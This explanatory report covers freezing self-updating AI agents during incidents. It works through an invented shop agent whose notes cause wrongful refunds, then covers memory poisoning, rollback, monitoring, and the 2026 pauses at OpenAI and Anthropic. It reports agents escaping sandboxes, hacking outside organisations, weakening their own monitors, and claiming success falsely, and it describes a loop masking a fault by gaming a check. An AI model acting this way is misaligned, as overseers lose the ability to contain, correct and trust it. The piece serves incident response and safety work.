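That is a maximum, since Cursor may not release a version every time it can. For its Tab model, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step. At that pace, it could release 84 to 112 versions a week if training took no extra time.

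The version in use on the seventh day may no longer have the fault, and investigators won't know at first which of the 34 versions introduced it. If the operator has kept every version, and the fault persisted once it appeared, investigators can test the middle version, discard half the candidates and repeat. This takes at most six rounds, but each round may need many tests because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Investigators need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears in 1% of runs. If the agent changes partway through those attempts, a series of results without the fault is hard to interpret.

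Version labels may also be wrong. *AgentEvolver* (2026) describes a rollback of version 1.0.3 of a self-revising agent, whose new prompt had not taken effect as intended. An investigator who trusted the label would have studied instructions that the agent wasn't following. Operators therefore need a copy of what was actually running and a log of every change that led to it. When OpenAI examined the overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, it suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem together.

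These reasons support saving versions more strongly than stopping updates. An operator who archives each version's weights, prompts, tools and memory can investigate the old version while updates continue. A freeze is necessary when the update process overwrites its own state, for example by merging and deleting notes every night. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that update themselves, recommends isolating a suspect item and recording its origins before deleting it. Operators may also have a legal duty not to alter the evidence. Freezing the agent doesn't stop its conversation logs from expiring, which happens after 30 days by default at Anthropic, according to Ezell and colleagues.

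### Incident records as training data

The shop's log contains dozens of wrongful refunds, and most of the customers who received them were delighted. If the loop runs on Thursday night, it will treat those conversations as successes. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each recorded action changes the weights as follows:

$$
\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).
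$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the action's score, $b$ is a typical score and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. If a refund scores higher than $b$, $R-b$ is positive and training makes similar refunds more likely. A loop that writes notes doesn't use this equation, but it can make the same mistake by saving the refund as a good example.

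Experiments with planted records show how easily this can happen. Chen and colleagues describe one in which three malicious records among 30 put an attacker's instruction into all 25 skills tested. In another, 80% of attacks that worked through a saved skill still worked after the original poisoned records were gone. Attackers design such records to spread, so an accidental fault may spread less easily. Still, once a loop has turned a bad record into a skill, deleting the record may not fix the skill.

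The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) seems to give the opposite advice. The coalition, a project of the standards body OASIS, tells organisations to use incident artefacts in later training. This could be reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements to score a model's outputs, or adversarial training, which uses attacks to teach a model to resist them.

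The order of the steps resolves the conflict. The framework puts this advice in the last stage of its incident process, "Lessons Learned", after the organisation has contained the incident, removed its causes and restored the service. On Thursday night, the only score for the refund conversations is the customer's rating. By the last stage, people have worked out which actions were wrong, so the shop can give the same conversations a low score, which makes $R-b$ negative and the refunds less likely.

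Throwing the records away would also be a mistake. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that remembers only successes lacks the failures and corrections that show where a lesson stops applying. Discarding failed examples also taught Cursor's model to make invalid tool calls.

The shop could hold back the refund conversations and let the loop learn from everything else if it knew which conversations to remove. Tracking which user inputs enter the training data, as the coalition advises, would make them easier to find. But on Thursday the shop knows only about the refunds its accountant happened to check, so it is safer to stop learning from all recent conversations until it knows how far the problem extends.

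### Changes that hide the fault

Suppose the accountant's check flags any refund with no return on file, and the loop receives each flag as a complaint. The loop may respond by adding a note that the agent should record a return as "expected" before paying. The flags then stop, but the shop still pays refunds for parcels that never come back, and the problem is harder to spot because the record now looks normal.

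A human engineer can also repair the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues point out that a filter may block a harmful answer while the memory behind it stays available for the next conversation. They cite a study in which corrupted shared memory looked like a fault in the model. An operator who made that mistake might retrain the model and leave the memory corrupted. If the retrained model happened to rely less on that memory, the fault would seem fixed, perhaps until a different question made the model use it again.

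*Sports Agent* (2026), which describes a self-updating system that answers questions about sports data, distinguishes several causes of failure that need different repairs. The agent may lack a general policy, have incorrect instructions for a task, fail to use the right instructions, or have an unclear division of labour between its components. A single failure may also be due to chance or bad data, and editing the agent immediately could fit it to that accident. The system therefore collects evidence, typically in daily batches, until there is enough to justify a change. Waiting is sensible after a wrong answer about a match but would be a poor way to handle unauthorised payments. The shop can gather its evidence by testing a saved copy of the agent that has no access to real money.

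Letting the agent repair itself is also risky, because its diagnosis may rest on the same false information that caused the failure. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a case in which Google's Gemini CLI tried to create a folder, failed, and carried on as if it had succeeded. It lost the user's files by moving them to the missing folder, and when asked to undo the damage, it searched for them there. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may need controls outside the agent. He relies on two anecdotes, neither of which involved an update loop. However, the shop's loop would have a similar problem on Thursday night, because it would draft a repair using the same ratings that favoured the refunds.

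### The risk from the next update

A bad change to shared state can affect every copy of an agent at once. Microsoft warns in its guidance on responding to AI incidents that a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a person reviews the first. A freeze can prevent further updates, but it can't undo one already in service.

How much that protection is worth depends on the gate. If each update has a probability $p$ of carrying a serious fault past the gate, and the faults are independent, the chance of at least one in $n$ updates is

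$$
1-(1-p)^n.
$$

If $p$, the chance that a single update introduces a serious fault, is 1%, another week of updates every five hours would have a 28% chance of introducing at least one. If $p$ is 0.1%, that chance would be about 3%, which many operators might accept.

But faults are not independent if the gate consistently misses the same kind of fault. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports a simulation of this problem, with ten candidate updates in each trial. A simple gate caused no harm in 3,000 trials when the evaluator overrated candidates slightly (a bias of 0.10), but 2,997 of 3,000 trials were harmful when the bias was 0.25. Increasing the test sample from 5,000 to 80,000 made no difference, because extra data doesn't correct a biased evaluator. These simulated results don't predict how often real gates fail, but they show why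 an operator should find out how a bad update passed before dismissing it as bad luck.

Google's experience with ordinary software also suggests that stopping changes reduces risk. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) attributes roughly 70% of Google's outages to changes. That figure doesn't measure how often automatic updates cause AI incidents, and some incidents have nothing to do with an update. If somebody had stolen the password to the shop's payment account, for example, freezing updates would do little good.

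### What a freeze costs

Software companies have imposed change freezes for years. A freeze usually begins when a service exceeds its error budget, the number of failures it may have before reliability takes priority over new features. In an example from Thurgood, a Google engineer, a service that promises 99.9% availability and receives a million requests in four weeks may fail on 1,000 of them. If it fails more often, the team halts changes until the service is back within its target. Thurgood still calls halting change undesirable.

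Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018) describe a freeze on new features as a last resort in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*. Google has frozen services for Black Friday and New Year, and it expects an unusual number of failures in the week after, when all the delayed changes reach users together. Hilton and colleagues advise using a freeze to make the service more reliable rather than to stockpile new features.

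An update loop can create the same backlog if it keeps collecting evidence and drafting candidate updates during the freeze. A freeze can also cause problems for reinforcement learning, which works best on data from the version being trained. If training continued privately for two weeks while users talked only to the frozen version, the data would come from an increasingly outdated version of the model. Pausing training as well would avoid this, but the model would miss two weeks of improvements.

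Those improvements vary in size. Apart from faster responses, Composer's gains in its A/B test were only about 2% to 3%. Tab improved more. Cursor reports that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher accept rate. Most products could do without gains of either size for a week. A freeze is more serious if it blocks the repair of a known fault, such as a security hole or a note that gives customers the wrong legal advice.

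Conditions also change while the agent stays the same. A courier may alter its tracking codes, or a new law may change the rules on returns. Attackers adapt too, and Chen and colleagues describe safety filters that developers repeatedly retrain on new attacks. If a freeze covers such a filter, it can become less effective within hours, whereas a garden furniture shop may hardly notice a week without updates.

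The shop can resume its improvements later, but it may never get the refunds back, and *Evidence-Governed Adoption* notes that some effects of an agent's actions are irreversible. For most agents, this favours freezing updates quickly when an incident comes to light and keeping the freeze short. The main exception is an agent that defends against active attackers.

### Choosing how much to freeze

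Operators can stop every lasting change, stop changes to selected parts of the agent, or stop everything except emergency fixes.

| Type of freeze | What can still change | Facts that favour it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | The cause is unknown and the operator can stop the harm without editing the agent | Known faults stay open |
| Selected parts | Parts that the investigation has cleared | The cause is confined to one part and reliable records show what depends on it | The parts may interact |
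| Emergency fixes allowed | Urgent repairs that a person has approved | Harm is continuing, or attackers are exploiting a known weakness | Exceptions become routine |

A full freeze makes most sense at the beginning. Google Cloud describes an escalation policy under which engineers block releases when a service has used up its 30-day error budget and nobody has found the root cause. The shop is in a similar position on Thursday, though a single unauthorised payment may be reason enough to freeze updates to an agent that handles money. The shop can stop the losses by refusing the agent's refund requests at the payment system, which preserves the evidence because it leaves the agent unchanged.

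Once the shop has traced the refunds to Monday's note, a partial freeze becomes more attractive. It might stop updates to shared memory and prompts but let the agent save a customer's preferred delivery address. As a direction for future research, *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) proposes storing every rule an agent learns with the evidence for it and the conditions under which it holds, so that developers can revise the rules whose assumptions have failed and leave the rest alone. Few agents keep such records, and without them the shop can't be sure which notes and skills the loop derived from Monday's note.

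Another reason for caution is that repairing an agent's memory can damage it. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested repairs across 24 combinations of memory system, workflow code and model. After an attacker had planted a false memory, repairs removed it in 86.3% of cases but preserved the good memories in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%, so in about 30% of cases the repair removed the false memory but damaged good ones. These results concern repairs rather than freezes, but they suggest freezing and copying the whole memory before anyone tries to remove an item from it.

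The parts of an agent can also interact, so an edit to the workflow code could make a frozen refund note more dangerous. A partial freeze is safest when the parts still changing can't give the frozen parts more power.

Google's freezes generally allow emergency fixes, but not always the same ones. Thurgood's policy exempts security fixes and fixes for the highest-priority faults. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* exempts urgent security fixes and repairs to whatever caused the increase in errors. For an agent, the narrower rule would admit only changes that reduce the current harm or close a serious security hole. Hilton and colleagues also describe a "silver bullet", a right to release a critical feature during a freeze. They want managers to have very few of these and to treat each use as a failure that needs a review.

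Emergency fixes may be needed before anyone understands the cause. Microsoft tries to reduce active harm within the first hour by blocking known bad inputs or restricting access. It extends these measures over the next 24 hours, and only then fixes the source of the problem. It treats blocklists as a stopgap. It also monitors the system after each stage, because one successful test proves little about a model whose answers vary.

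An emergency fix can affect what the loop learns. If the shop blocks automatic refunds above £50, the loop may learn to issue two £40 refunds instead, since these still please the customer. Chen and colleagues warn more generally that changes to safety filters influence later updates. The shop should therefore let a person write and approve the fix, but keep the loop off while the fix is in place. Whether this blocks the repair depends on the order in which the shop saves, stops and restores each part of the agent.

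## How a freeze is carried out

By Thursday afternoon, the shop's payment system is rejecting the agent's refund requests, so no more money is leaving. Before the update loop runs again at two in the morning, the shop has to copy the agent and its logs, stop everything that can change it, pin the version, set aside suspect notes and training data, decide whether the agent should keep working, and check that the freeze is working. The order matters because clearing the memory first, for instance, would leave investigators without the note that caused the refunds.

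### Who gives the order

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends that a company be able to take at least one containment measure within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, even without knowing the root cause. This is realistic only if somebody already has the authority to act. Microsoft therefore recommends a named owner for each stage of the response, written conditions for starting and ending it, and a decision tree for containment.

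Part of a sample division of duties from the Coalition for Secure AI appears below. "Accountable" means having the final say, and "responsible" means doing the work. The incident commander is whoever runs the response.

| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
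| Investigate the technical cause | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take the model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |

Under this scheme, an engineer switches the model off, but only the commander can order it, after hearing from the lawyers. That could be slow at eleven at night. The sample also has no row for stopping updates while the agent keeps working. The coalition expects organisations to adapt the sample, and the shop could reasonably let the engineer on duty freeze updates without approval, since an unnecessary freeze does little harm and is easy to lift. The commander would still decide whether to shut the model down.

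The coalition also says contracts must define each company's role in an incident. The shop's contract with its provider should at least specify how to get a pinned version and whom to call.

### Copying the agent first

The coalition tells responders to make forensic copies before containment, including the weights and the vector database, the index an agent uses to search its memory by meaning. Microsoft puts containment before investigation. The two approaches conflict only if a containment measure changes the agent. The block on refunds doesn't change it, so the block can come first. Resetting the memory, which the coalition also lists as a containment measure, has to wait until the copies are safe.

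Investigators need more than a copy of the agent's files to explain what it did. Ezell and colleagues ask for three kinds of record. Activity logs should cover every component, including the filters and the code around the model, with timestamps and identifiers that link the entries. System records should list the data, feedback, training methods and code changes behind each version, along with settings such as the random seed. Tool records should show what the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, and the tool's state before, during and after use.

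The tool records may show what went wrong in the shop's case. The log shows that the agent asked to refund £60 for an order. Investigators can tell only from the state of the order system at that moment whether the agent ignored a missing return or saw a false entry saying that the parcel had arrived, and these two faults need different repairs.

Investigators will also want the model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working out what to do. Ezell and colleagues think these traces can help identify every type of cause they consider, but warn that a trace doesn't always match the process that produced the action. They use EchoLeak to show why full records matter. This flaw let an email with hidden instructions extract private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. The public notices described the flaw but left out the details needed to work out why Copilot followed the instructions.

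Their list covers agents in general. An agent with an update loop needs a few more records: the candidate updates waiting for a decision, the ones the gate rejected, the evidence for each decision, and the version of the evaluator that scored them. Even a perfect copy of the agent won't show whether the evaluator favoured refunds.

On Thursday, the shop should ask its provider to suspend any scheduled deletion of logs. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation needs more time. Under some customers' agreements the provider stores nothing, which may make a full investigation impossible. Logs also contain names, addresses and complaints, so the incident report can use a redacted version while the complete copy stays available to investigators. Microsoft advises settling this conflict between protecting privacy and preserving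 evidence before an incident.

Since the agent is still running, its memory may change while the shop copies it. The shop can make one copy immediately and another after stopping all changes, then compare the two to see what changed in between.

### Stopping updates already under way

Several other programs can still change the agent after the nightly loop is switched off. The agent saves its own notes during conversations, and a maintenance job may merge duplicates. A deployment tool may be about to release a prompt that somebody approved on Wednesday. The shop can stop these programs one by one, or it can withdraw permission to write wherever the agent's state is stored. Withdrawing permission also blocks changes from programs that nobody remembered. But conversations could fail if the software can't handle a failed save, so the shop should test this before an incident.

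A program that started before the freeze may still finish after it. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to handle this in TaskVM, a system for supervising agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. TaskVM gives each task an epoch number, which can only go up. When the user pauses the agent, it halts at the end of the current step. If the user then changes the instructions, the number rises by one. The agent may still be preparing an action under the old instructions, but TaskVM discards that action when it arrives because it carries the old number.

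Yang and colleagues designed this for tasks rather than for updates to an agent, but the rule carries over easily. Let $E$ be the current epoch and $e(\hat{u}_t)$ the epoch in which work on a candidate update began. The agent's state then changes only if the candidate passes the gate and its number is current:

$$
z_{t+1} =
\begin{cases}
\mathrm{Apply}(z_t, \hat{u}_t) & \text{if } g_t = 1 \text{ and } e(\hat{u}_t) = E,\\
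z_t & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

Suppose the loop drafted a note on Wednesday night, in epoch 7, and the tests on it are still running at four on Thursday afternoon, when the shop declares a freeze and raises the epoch to 8. The note passes its tests at ten past four, but the software discards it because it carries the number 7. Without that check, the note would enter the agent's memory during the freeze. A repair that a person writes and approves during the freeze carries the number 8, so the software accepts it.

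Even with the epoch, the shop needs to switch off the loop, which could otherwise start a new draft under number 8. The check and the save also need to be a single operation. If the software checks the number a second before four o'clock and saves the note a second after, the old note gets in. Raising the number doesn't affect actions that TaskVM has already sent, but TaskVM has a separate rollback function that can undo some of them and compensate for others. A new number also wouldn't stop a save in progress, so the shop should wait for such saves to finish before it makes its second copy.

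Yang and colleagues tested TaskVM on 36 tasks, and it passed the check for stopping when told to in all of them. It restored an earlier state in only four of the six trials that called for it. Two comparison agents never did, but neither had a restore function, so that comparison adds little. These are small numbers from tasks in ordinary applications, and an update loop with several programs writing to one memory could be harder to stop.

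Conversations that are already open need separate treatment. If the agent looked up Monday's note at five to four, the note is part of that conversation and will keep influencing it even if the stored copy is changed or deleted. The shop should end such conversations or pass them to staff.

### Pinning the version and setting aside suspect material

The shop now needs a record that exactly identifies the frozen agent's weights, prompt, tools, workflow code, settings and saved memory. A provider may use one general name for a series of models, so the same name might refer to different weights next week. The coalition recommends logging the model's name and version with its activity, partly to detect unauthorised swaps. If a staged release has left two versions in service, the shop has to pin both or send all customers to one.

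The coalition has a playbook for attacks that plant false records in an agent's memory. Responders first suspend access to the affected part of the memory and isolate the session. Analysts then receive a copy and compare the suspect records with earlier harmless ones. Records are deleted or relabeled only after this comparison. The same order suits accidental faults, because repairs in *MemSecBench* often damaged good memories and a suspended record is easier to restore than a deleted one.

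On Thursday, the shop doesn't yet know which note caused the wrongful refunds, but it knows from its payment records that the first one went out on Tuesday. It can suspend every note the agent has saved since Monday afternoon, though this temporarily removes useful ones too, such as a warning about a slow courier. That cutoff is provisional because the fault could be older than the first wrongful refund anyone noticed.

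Suspending an agent's notes is itself a lasting change, because it alters what the agent can look up. A person should make the change, log it and give the result a new version name. Investigators can then reproduce the fault on a copy that still has the notes, while customers use the version without them.

The shop should also hold back the conversations from the same period, including any that a program has already exported for training or sent to the provider. A file waiting for next week's training run is easy to forget during an incident because it doesn't affect the agent yet.

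### Limited service, rollback or shutdown

The shop can now decide what the agent may do while the investigation continues. The coalition matches containment to the type of system, and for agents it suggests disabling tools and tightening authorisation. Without the payment tool, the shop's agent can still track parcels and explain how to return a sofa. Disabling a tool works when a fault leads to an action that the shop can block from outside. It wouldn't work if the agent were telling customers that they had no legal right to a refund, because the agent doesn't need a tool to say that.

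A rollback is a better choice in that case if the shop has an earlier version it trusts. Monday afternoon's version is a good candidate only if the accountant checks the preceding weeks and finds no wrongful refunds. If every available version is doubtful, or if the possible harm is severe, the shop should shut the agent down. Microsoft points out that inaccurate medical guidance is a very different risk from inaccurate trivia, so the same error rate could justify a shutdown at a clinic and limited service at a quiz app.

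Some methods described as rollback leave the memory in place and only tell the model to ignore recent events. *ChronoMem* (2026), which describes version control for agent memory, compares restoring a complete earlier copy with this prompt-only method. Under the prompt-only method, the agent can still access Monday's note, and relying on the model to follow the instruction is too weak a safeguard against unauthorised payments.

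Rolling back the agent does not bring the money back. Yang and colleagues divide an agent's actions into reversible ones, such as typing a draft that it can clear; ones it can compensate for, such as sending a wrong message, which it can follow with a cancellation; and irreversible ones, such as a completed financial settlement. The shop will have to write to its customers about the refunds, and it can identify them from the logs it copied at the start.

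### Checking that nothing is still changing

The shop can check most of the frozen agent for changes with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single character in the system prompt produces a different hash. The shop hashes the prompt, memory, tools and workflow code as soon as it has stopped the updates, then hashes them again later and compares the results. Matching hashes at five and six o'clock are weak evidence that the freeze worked, because the loop doesn't start until two in the morning. The important comparison is on Friday, after every scheduled job has had a chance to run.

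Because the provider holds the weights, the shop can't calculate a hash for them. It can check the version identifier that comes with each response, if the provider supplies one, and repeat a fixed set of test conversations. The answers will vary even if the model hasn't changed. If the agent makes a certain mistake in 10% of conversations, the count in a batch of 100 will usually fall between 4 and 16. A test of that size can reveal a large change but could easily miss a small one. Microsoft advises testing on varied inputs and setting explicit conditions for ending the monitoring.

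An agent's own statement that it has stopped updating is poor evidence that it has. In TaskVM, a separate verifier checks new screenshots rather than relying on the acting agent's claim that it has finished a task. Both roles used the same underlying model in the experiments, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separating them doesn't rule out shared errors. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the systems that monitored them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. The agent must therefore be unable to interfere with the mechanism that freezes it.

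### How one bad instruction spreads

Suppose the fault had started in the system prompt instead of the memory. On Monday night, the loop adds the sentence "Settle complaints in a single reply whenever possible." On Tuesday, a customer complains about a late parcel. Asking for the parcel back would take a second reply, so the agent refunds her immediately. She rates the agent highly, and it saves a note that people with late parcels prefer an instant refund.

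By Thursday there are dozens of similar notes. On Friday, a program selects the week's best-rated conversations as examples for fine-tuning. Training runs the following week, and the new weights go into service on Wednesday. How much work it takes to undo Monday's sentence depends on when somebody notices it.

| When the shop finds the fault | What the fault has affected | What the shop must restore or set aside |
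|---|---|---|
| Tuesday morning | Prompt | The earlier prompt |
| Thursday | Prompt and memory | Also the notes saved since Monday and anything derived from them |
| Saturday | Prompt, memory and training file | Also the exported conversations |
| Thursday of the next week | All of these and the weights | Also the weights from before the training run |

The training examples might not contain the original sentence. If they only show an agent paying and a customer saying thank you, a search for the wording won't find them. If each conversation has a version label, as AWS recommends, the shop can retrieve every conversation that took place after Monday's change. Otherwise, somebody has to judge the conversations one by one.

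*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) uses the term "ratchet problem" to mean that the longer a bad change stays in place, the less an operator achieves by reversing only the layer where it began. The paper divides an agent into five layers: its original training, its later safety training, its stored description of itself, its memory and any further changes to its weights. A change in the description affects what the agent stores in memory, and memory affects the data available for later training.

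Tallam gives each layer $\ell$ a score for how hard it is to govern:

$$
g_\ell = \frac{\mu_\ell\, c_\ell\,(1-r_\ell)}{o_\ell+\varepsilon}.
$$

The score rises with how often the layer changes ($\mu_\ell$) and how strongly it affects behaviour downstream ($c_\ell$). It falls as the layer becomes easier to reverse ($r_\ell$) or observe ($o_\ell$), and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that avoids division by zero. With illustrative values, the agent's description of itself scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and changes to the weights 0.90. Tallam chose the inputs by judgement, so the ranking is not independent evidence for the argument. The formula does show why a prompt that changes every day may worry an operator less than weights that change once a month.

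On this view, slow review is itself a risk, because a bad change spreads while it waits for review. Tallam asks operators to review memory at the pace of memory and weights at the pace of weights. This makes more sense for the shop than the paper's conclusion that operators should review an agent at the pace of the deepest layer that is changing. Taken literally, that conclusion would be odd advice for the shop, because its weights change less often than its memory. The shop should therefore check new notes before Friday's export and the exported file before training begins.

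### Restoring the prompt alone

Tallam tested the first part of the ratchet with an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini. The agent's original description told it to be careful and open about uncertainty, while an edited version told it to be concise and decisive. With the edited version in place, simulated users repeatedly asked for speed and few caveats, and the agent decided what to store in memory. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories.

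The agent faced five awkward decisions, such as what to do about a suspicious payment just below the threshold for manual review. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored its answers from 1 to 7.

| Description | Memories | Decisive style | Match with current description |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Careful | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | Kept | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Careful again | Kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

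The share of the change that survived was

$$
\frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0}=0.68.
$$

About two-thirds of the shift towards decisiveness remained after the description returned to its original wording. Anyone who inspected only the description would have thought the agent was back to normal.

The experiment suggests that memories can outweigh a restored prompt. It is weaker evidence for the ratchet, because it doesn't establish that the edited prompt led the agent to store those memories. One of the training messages asked the agent to remember that the team valued speed over completeness, so an agent that stayed brisk was partly doing what its users wanted. The experiment also didn't test an agent that received the same requests under the careful description throughout. That agent might have stored the same memories and scored 5.4 as well. Tallam calls the experiment preliminary.

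A follow-up used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten tasks and three runs of each. It replaced the judge with a measure of the distance in meaning between an answer and an unedited agent's answer. After Tallam restored the description, this distance averaged 78% of its earlier size for GPT-4o mini and 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A second measure, which counted changed characters, gave higher figures, but these partly reflected shorter answers.

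This follow-up is weaker evidence than it appears from its percentages. The memories were 50 general technical questions and answers that had nothing to do with being decisive, so they couldn't have carried the edited instruction forward. Tallam acknowledges that any extra text given to the model might have shifted its answers by a similar amount. The follow-up also used only one reference answer for each task and run, so we can't tell how much the answers would have differed by chance. Tallam plans a larger study that includes neutral filler text of the same length as the memories.

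In that plan, an experimenter who restores the description and clears the memory gives the model exactly the same input as before the edit, because the model keeps nothing between calls. Likewise, if the weights haven't changed, the shop should be able to roll back to Monday's behaviour, apart from random variation, by restoring the prompt, memory, tools, workflow code and settings from a single Monday copy. Restoring only the prompt may not be enough. Once a training run has used the week's conversations, the shop also needs the earlier weights, which it can restore only if it or the provider has kept them.

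## What OpenAI and Anthropic paused after the 2026 incidents

The shop's freeze is an invented example. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work after their agents did things nobody had authorised. The pauses covered unreleased models that were in development or in use by the companies' own staff. They did not cover the self-updating of products that customers were using.

The pauses also differ in kind. Stopping reinforcement learning (RL) is a freeze because the model's weights no longer change, while stopping an evaluation is closer to a shutdown because an evaluation tests a model without training it.

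| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What kept running | Length | What came before the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-running model (disclosed 20 July) | The model got around its containment | Staff use of the model | Apparently, other internal models | Weeks | New monitoring did better on old failures |
| OpenAI, RL training (announced 18 August) | Hugging Face incident and concern about Astra | RL on the latest models due for release | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
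| OpenAI, largest RL run | The same | The run itself | The same | Until 28 August | Smaller runs, then new security requirements |
| Anthropic, cyber evaluations (disclosed 31 August) | Claude broke into three organisations during tests | External tests of unreleased models and, briefly, in-house ones | Most other work | Brief for in-house tests, not stated for external ones | New safeguards |
| Anthropic, RL training (disclosed 31 August) | The same | Higher-risk training environments | Apparently, lower-risk environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Real-time monitoring and stronger containment |
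| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | RL training and internal use of frontier models | Security tests by AI agents | 11 days, to 1 October | Repairs, better monitoring and shutdown |

### The model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff

OpenAI's first pause came before its best-known incident. On 20 July, the company disclosed that it had stopped internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model got around its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. When OpenAI disclosed the pause, staff had already been using the model again for several weeks.

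Before restoring access, OpenAI built a new monitoring system and tested it on a small set of past cases in which the model had misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. OpenAI then gave staff limited access, with deliberately cautious safeguards that it continued to adjust.

This was in effect a regression test of the monitor. It's decent evidence that OpenAI would notice the same misbehaviour if it happened again, but weaker evidence that it would notice new kinds.

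The next day OpenAI announced a much more serious incident. During internal cybersecurity tests in July, its models had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). For those tests, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it described on 20 July so that it could find out what the models could do. The incident shows that OpenAI had tested its safeguards for one use of its models and left another use without them. Because the new monitor wasn't running, the incident doesn't show that it was bad.

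### The August pause and the run that waited longer

On 7 August, OpenAI said that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on which capabilities require extra protection. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reported that OpenAI halted any Astra work that did not meet its new controls. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

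The wider pause became public on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and gives both the incident and Astra as reasons for the added urgency. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI told journalists its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. Yet OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes a two-week pause "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to strengthen the systems used for training. The incident seems at least to have set the timing of the pause.

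The pause was far from total. Smaller training runs and evaluations went on, as did other research and work on products for customers.

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs and evaluations to check how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. The large run restarted on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place, though on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The sequence resembles a staged release, except that the company expanded training in steps rather than customer access.

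### One workload at a time

OpenAI's August account describes how the company decided what could restart, which is useful for anyone planning a partial freeze. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped all frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then restored a limited, more secure way of executing code and went through the remaining workloads one by one, resuming some under the new controls and requiring further changes before others could restart.

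In this arrangement, everything in the affected group stays off until somebody clears it. The alternative, turning off only what looks suspicious, requires knowing in advance where the danger is. OpenAI had reason to doubt that it knew, because its monitoring had covered the work it considered most dangerous, mainly internal deployments and frontier RL training, but not every training run or test that used tools.

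A workload had to meet several new requirements before it could resume. Code written by a model and software that the model's output might compromise had to run in a more strongly isolated environment. OpenAI arranged its network controls so that a single break-in would not open a path to the internet. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, which are permissions that a program holds even when it doesn't need them.

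Astra and other cyber-related work had to meet the strictest version of these requirements. On 18 August, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first, which makes sense because some of that research was meant to produce the evidence for restarting everything else.

OpenAI writes that all this brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no figure for the pause. Forlini cites experts who estimate that the compute for investigating the hack cost $4 million to $15 million, which does not include the cost of the pause.

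### An alert, then half an hour to rule it out

The new monitoring system uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. If they flag activity as worrying, more sophisticated automated investigators examine the model's tool actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

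OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects such activity. A likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers the highest-priority alert, which goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The second half of the rule is more important. It lets an engineer stop a run that may have cost a great deal of money without first proving that something has gone wrong, and it requires somebody to prove that nothing has. A company could apply the same rule to an automatic update loop, where an unnecessary pause would probably cost the company less than it costs OpenAI.

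Still, the rule allows a lot of time. If $d$ is the delay in minutes between a dangerous action and the moment the monitor surfaces it, and both teams and software use all the time they have, the activity can continue for

$$
T = d + 30 + 30 = d + 60
$$

minutes. The two limits do nothing to reduce $d$. If the monitor never notices the action, the clock never starts. An hour is short for a committee but long for a program that can send thousands of requests.

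Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes OpenAI's pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI, people decide whether to pause. Anthropic's equivalent is closer to an automatic stop. Nolan reports that it scans a model's actions during a task, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. This is quicker than waiting for a person to decide, but a false alarm ends legitimate work before anyone has reviewed it.

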